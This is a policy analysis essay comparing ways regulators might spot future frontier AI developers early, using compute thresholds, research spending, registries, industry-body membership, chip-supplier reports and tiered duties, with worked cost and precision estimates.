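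Ability also depends on how much compute a model uses after training. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AISI, reports that letting agents use far more compute on each task changed both their measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A threshold based on training compute would not distinguish between two developers with the same model, even though the one with more chips to run it on could do more with it.

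Verification is less reliable in practice than it sounds. Before McCandlish's statement, well-informed outsiders' estimates for Claude were wrong by a factor of three or more, and they learned this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Regulators could demand records, but only if they already knew which company to ask.

A compute threshold could still serve as a first filter, but these results suggest that those now in force are too high to catch newcomers early. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's, would have caught all seven developers in the table by the time they neared the frontier. DeepSeek would have crossed it with V2 in May 2024 or, if V2 fell just short, with V3 that December. OpenAI would have crossed it only with GPT-3.5 itself, so even this threshold would have given no warning unless the duty began during training.

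The drawback of a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP is that it would cover more models. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and some fraction of those would have exceeded 10²⁴. That would be far too many to inspect, though probably not too many to register with a short form. The threshold would also need lowering as training becomes more efficient, which would add more models.

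## Choosing whom to watch before a threshold is crossed

A threshold low enough to catch newcomers early produces a long list of organisations, most of which will never reach the frontier. This would be true even with a very accurate test, because so few organisations ever get there.

### What an accurate test does with a rare event

Suppose that a regulator has 100 candidates and that three of them will reach the frontier. It has a test that flags 90% of the future frontier developers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average:

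- correct flags = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7
- false alarms = 0.1 × 97 = 9.7
- precision = 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 9.7) = 22%

On average, the test flags about 12 organisations, of which fewer than three will reach the frontier. It has a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three that will (1 − 0.9³). If the regulator starts with 1,000 candidates and only three will succeed, precision falls below 3%.

Whether 22% is good enough depends on what the organisations on the list have to do. If each spends $20,000 a year filling in a form, the false alarms cost a total of $194,000 a year, which seems a small price for learning about two or three future frontier developers early. If each has to host inspectors and pay for outside audits at $20 million a year, the same false alarms cost $194 million a year, and some of the start-ups among them might not survive. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, but the test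 results imply that a duty is worth attaching to this list only if its value for one future frontier developer is more than 4.6 times its cost to each organisation (12.4 ÷ 2.7).

### Research spending as the trigger

*Entity-based regulation* regulates companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research counts only if its stated or foreseeable aim is a model with broad, human-like abilities.

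They prefer this approach because models change faster than the companies that make them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little compute to meet the thresholds then under discussion. Compute is also hard to define, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. Some dangers, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee, aren't tied to any one model.

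The $1 billion line would have given little warning of Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so it was probably below the line that year. If its spending grew about fourfold the next year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, its planned spending for 2024 would have crossed the line in January, less than two months before Claude 3 Opus took the lead. The rule might have identified xAI about a year before Grok 4, if spending on its own data centre counted as research. It would have missed DeepSeek, whose total computing costs were around half a billion dollars by experts' estimates.

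The main advantage of a rule based on planned spending is that it can cover a company with no model and no customers. Safe Superintelligence would come under the rule as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year, whereas a revenue condition could exempt it for much longer. But outsiders can't see a private company's plans, so the regulator would depend on newcomers to disclose theirs.

Later proposals add conditions, which makes them slower to cover newcomers. Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A newcomer's duties would begin only once it had met both the compute condition and one of the financial conditions.

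The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has three tiers. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the lowest covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The middle tier requires over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, and the top tier requires $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. The bill adds up the figures for a company and its affiliates over 36 months, which should catch a developer that builds up gradually. But for most newcomers of the past few years, the 10²⁶ condition would have applied too late.

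### Registration and compulsory membership

A registry would require much less of developers. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they had used, which tests they had run and what they knew about the model's risks. They would not have to pass any tests. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration.

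The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model. Hadfield's reasoning is that governments lack knowledge of models beyond that point, whether or not danger begins there. But the threshold would have been a poor way to find newcomers, because by outside estimates Claude 3 Opus and R1 both used less compute than GPT-4. Registration is a small enough burden to work with the lower threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the government would still learn about a model only when the developer wanted to deploy it.

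Compulsory membership of an industry body goes further. American securities brokers have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that an AI equivalent could write rules faster than a government agency and pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress doesn't let agencies do. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the SEC would oversee the new AI body. Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise such organisations.

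Supporters disagree about who should have to join. Thomas would start with any organisation that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and would add others case by case if they had clearly organised themselves to avoid the rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts 10²⁶ only as a placeholder until experts develop a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Laboratories that score above the benchmark threshold would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the review before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

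None of these triggers gives much notice. Of seven developers that neared the frontier, only xAI would have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP beforehand. Benchmarks better show who is at the frontier, but they require a finished model, and 30 days is hardly enough time to hire an inspector. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to test for those abilities. Outside testers could do so instead, but only at companies they already know about.

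### Reports from chip sellers and cloud companies

Suppliers know who has a lot of computing power before any model exists, and they can report it without the newcomer's cooperation. An American executive order from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a related trigger. As Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, it set a line for data centres at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At an H100's top 16-bit speed, that is:

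10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

xAI's first 100,000 chips in Memphis would have been just short of the line in September 2024. The second 100,000 would have taken the site over it in about February 2025, five months before Grok 4, if the order had still been in force. Counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 does about twice as fast, would move the date back to September. DeepSeek's known chips had only about 5% of the required capacity, and a laboratory that rented chips at several sites might never have reached the line at any of them.

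A rule based on customers would probably work better than one based on buildings. Suppose anyone who sold or rented out 10,000 advanced AI chips had to name the user. Whoever sold High-Flyer its A100s would have reported the sale in 2021, at least three years before R1. Google would probably have reported Anthropic in 2023, and Oracle would have reported the 20,000 H100s that xAI used for Grok 2. These results make the rule look better than it is, because the figure of 10,000 is based on DeepSeek's own history. The rule would also have flagged Inflection and an unknown number of companies that use chips for advertising, self-driving cars or drug research.

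Sellers don't always know who will use their chips. Anthropic leases some of its newest chips from a finance company that buys them, so the reports would have to name the user as well as the buyer. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear in the reports. The reporting threshold would also have to rise over time. A stock of 10,000 A100s was remarkable in 2021, but by 2026 Reflection AI was renting roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents and had yet to come near the frontier.

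*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a stronger measure, which is to limit the latest chips to developers that accept oversight. Those chips are scarce, so developers would have a good reason to accept, and secret training runs would become harder. But wrongly denying a company chips could stop its work altogether, so this is a heavy duty in the sense of the earlier calculation.

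The table estimates when each proposal would have identified the two newcomers.

| Proposal | Indicator | Anthropic, first led in February 2024 | DeepSeek, released R1 in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion research trigger | Past or planned spending | Perhaps January 2024 | Not before R1 |
| Registration above GPT-4's size | Training compute | Not with Claude 3 Opus | Not with R1 |
| Membership at 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute | Perhaps April 2026 | Not known to qualify by the end of 2025 |
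| Membership by benchmark | Test scores | July 2023 to February 2024, depending on the cut-off | November 2024 to January 2025, depending on the cut-off |
| Supplier reports at 10,000 chips | Computing capacity | Probably 2023 | 2021 |

### How regulators choose the most important banks

Bank regulators combine several indicators into a score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, collects 13 indicators from the world's largest banks each year. They fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the total: size, links to other financial institutions, services that would be hard to replace, complexity and cross-border business. For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's figure by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. If a bank scores 300 for size and 200, 100, 200 and 250 in the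 other categories, its overall score is:

(300 + 200 + 100 + 200 + 250) ÷ 5 = 210

A bank that scores at least 130 points counts as systemically important and has to hold extra capital, in steps from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130. The list typically has about 30 banks in a given year.

A similar score has some appeal for AI because one bad figure couldn't decide the result, and a share of the total doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a deeper similarity between AI and banking, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service can also become more dangerous after its release, which is unusual for a drug.

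The comparison fails mainly because a bank's score measures how much damage its failure would do now. Banks rarely become systemically important within two years of opening, so regulators don't need the score to predict newcomers, but xAI got close to the best model in about that time. A score based on shares also favours organisations that are already large. At the end of 2024, the five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates together had about 1.46 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's known 5,000 would have earned it 34 points for computing power, far below the cutoff of 130, but it released R1 three weeks later.

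The data on AI companies are also much worse. If DeepSeek had 50,000 H100-generation chips, as Dylan Patel guessed, it would have scored about 330 points instead of 34. Averaging several indicators only partly solves this problem, because they tend to rise and fall together.

Designating companies case by case avoids relying on a formula, but it can be slow and easy to challenge. In 2013 and 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators, designated four non-bank companies for stricter supervision. One of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by late 2018. Thomas considers such committees too cumbersome to supervise AI.

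### Objections to early targeting

Any rule that works early will reach some companies while they are still small. Most current proposals avoid this by waiting. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), said that tying coverage to large research budgets lets smaller companies get on with building technology. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models aren't at the frontier. Thomas thinks that start-ups developing new models should be members, partly so that they have a say in the rules, and that the cost would be trivial next to a frontier-scale computing bill. That argument is reasonable for a company with $1 billion, but not for most of the 100 candidates in the calculation, for which only something as light as Hadfield's disclosure form seems justified.

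Regulation can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Google and Anthropic have both proposed rules for their future competitors, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that leading laboratories can afford certification more easily than start-ups and open-source developers can. Thomas agrees that existing members would want membership criteria that suit them. In Thomas's design, the government supervisor sets the criteria, and independent governors outnumber industry governors on the board.

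Critics doubt that this would be enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that expulsion from such a body could shut a company out of the market, while closer government supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It prefers several specialised bodies, with the government making any coercive decisions. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) also gives industry bodies only a narrow role. A more specific reason to leave early identification to a public agency is that if an industry body kept the watch list, the leading companies could learn who their next rivals were.

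A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and employment cases. They add that only five to ten American firms are near the frontier, so evasion would be obvious. California's SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, already counts affiliates' revenue. These replies are convincing for known companies but weaker for newcomers, because nobody is watching them yet.

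Developers abroad are harder to regulate. Hadfield would do it through their customers, by making it illegal for a foreign company to sell an unregistered model to a business in the country. Thomas would similarly bar cloud companies from offering uncertified foreign models, while acknowledging that determined individuals would still find ways to use them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that very strict British rules could deprive people in Britain of AI's benefits while doing little to reduce global risk. Controls on sales also give almost no early warning, since a developer can train a model without customers in the country that regulates it, and DeepSeek didn't need American or British customers to train R1.

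Secret government projects could escape all of these rules. A government doesn't need to sell its model, and it can exempt itself from its own laws and classify its suppliers' reports. Even GCRI's careful searches missed projects with no public presence. Unusual chip purchases, construction or electricity use might still reveal a large project, but finding it would be more a job for intelligence agencies than for an AI regulator.

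A spending trigger would miss a company that builds on someone else's expensive open-weight model and spends very little itself. SB 53 instead counts the computing operations used in both the original training run and any later modifications. If a developer released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a small firm that modified it might be covered.

Thomas would put the main duty on companies that offer open-weight models to users. These companies could deploy only models on a public register, and would have to attest that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. The government would test the registered models at its own expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the leading companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer, but think heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure would then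 be justified.

### Duties that rise with the evidence

One way to handle low precision is to start with a wide list and light duties, adding duties only as the evidence gets stronger. Caputo gives a reason to start with a wide list, arguing that European officials probably rely on knowing which few companies matter and that this will stop working if new methods let many more companies build frontier models.

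The table sketches one possible scheme. The one-year limit in the second step comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines frontier AI as AI that is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

| Step | What qualifies an organisation | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers report that it has at least 1% as much computing power as the largest user, or it trains a model with over 10²⁴ FLOP | Fill in a short confidential form each year |
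| 2 | It spends or plans to spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, or its best model is within a year of the leader | Give notice of large training runs and report serious incidents |
| 3 | Government tests put its best model within six months of the leader or find dangerous abilities | Accept outside audits and resident evaluators |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so the computing line in the first step would have been about 17,000. The line would rise automatically as the largest user's computing grew.

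The earlier assumptions give a rough idea of the savings. All 100 candidates fill in the $20,000 form, and the 12.4 that the first test flags move to the second step, at an assumed $1 million each. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would then send 2.4 future frontier developers and one false alarm to the third step, at $20 million each. The total is:

$2 million + $12.4 million + $68 million ≈ $82 million a year

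Imposing the heaviest duties on every organisation flagged by the first test would cost $248 million. Requiring a second test before imposing them raises precision from 22% to 71%, but it also raises the average number of future frontier developers missed from 0.3 to 0.6 out of three. The missed developers still have to fill in forms, so the regulator knows that they exist.

These savings depend on the second test adding new information. If the two tests always flagged the same organisations, all 12.4 would reach the top step and the scheme would save nothing. The third step therefore uses direct tests of models instead of more data about money or chips.

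The FRONTIER Act already has tiers of duties, and King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that only very large developers would need an assessment by a licensed independent organisation. Congress could add a lower tier for companies that haven't reached 10²⁶ operations. The agency running it would need enough staff to read the companies' forms and enough security to protect them, since a leak would reveal companies' plans to their rivals. Some start-ups might try to get into a higher tier, since Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige and a company could use it to attract investors.

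Delay may be the most serious drawback. xAI released Grok 4 only 13 months after its Memphis data centre was announced, and a regulator that reviewed its list once a year could have taken most of that time to move the company to the next step. To avoid this, the regulator would have to require companies to report within weeks of meeting a new condition, as the EU does for training compute, and would have to act on those reports just as quickly.
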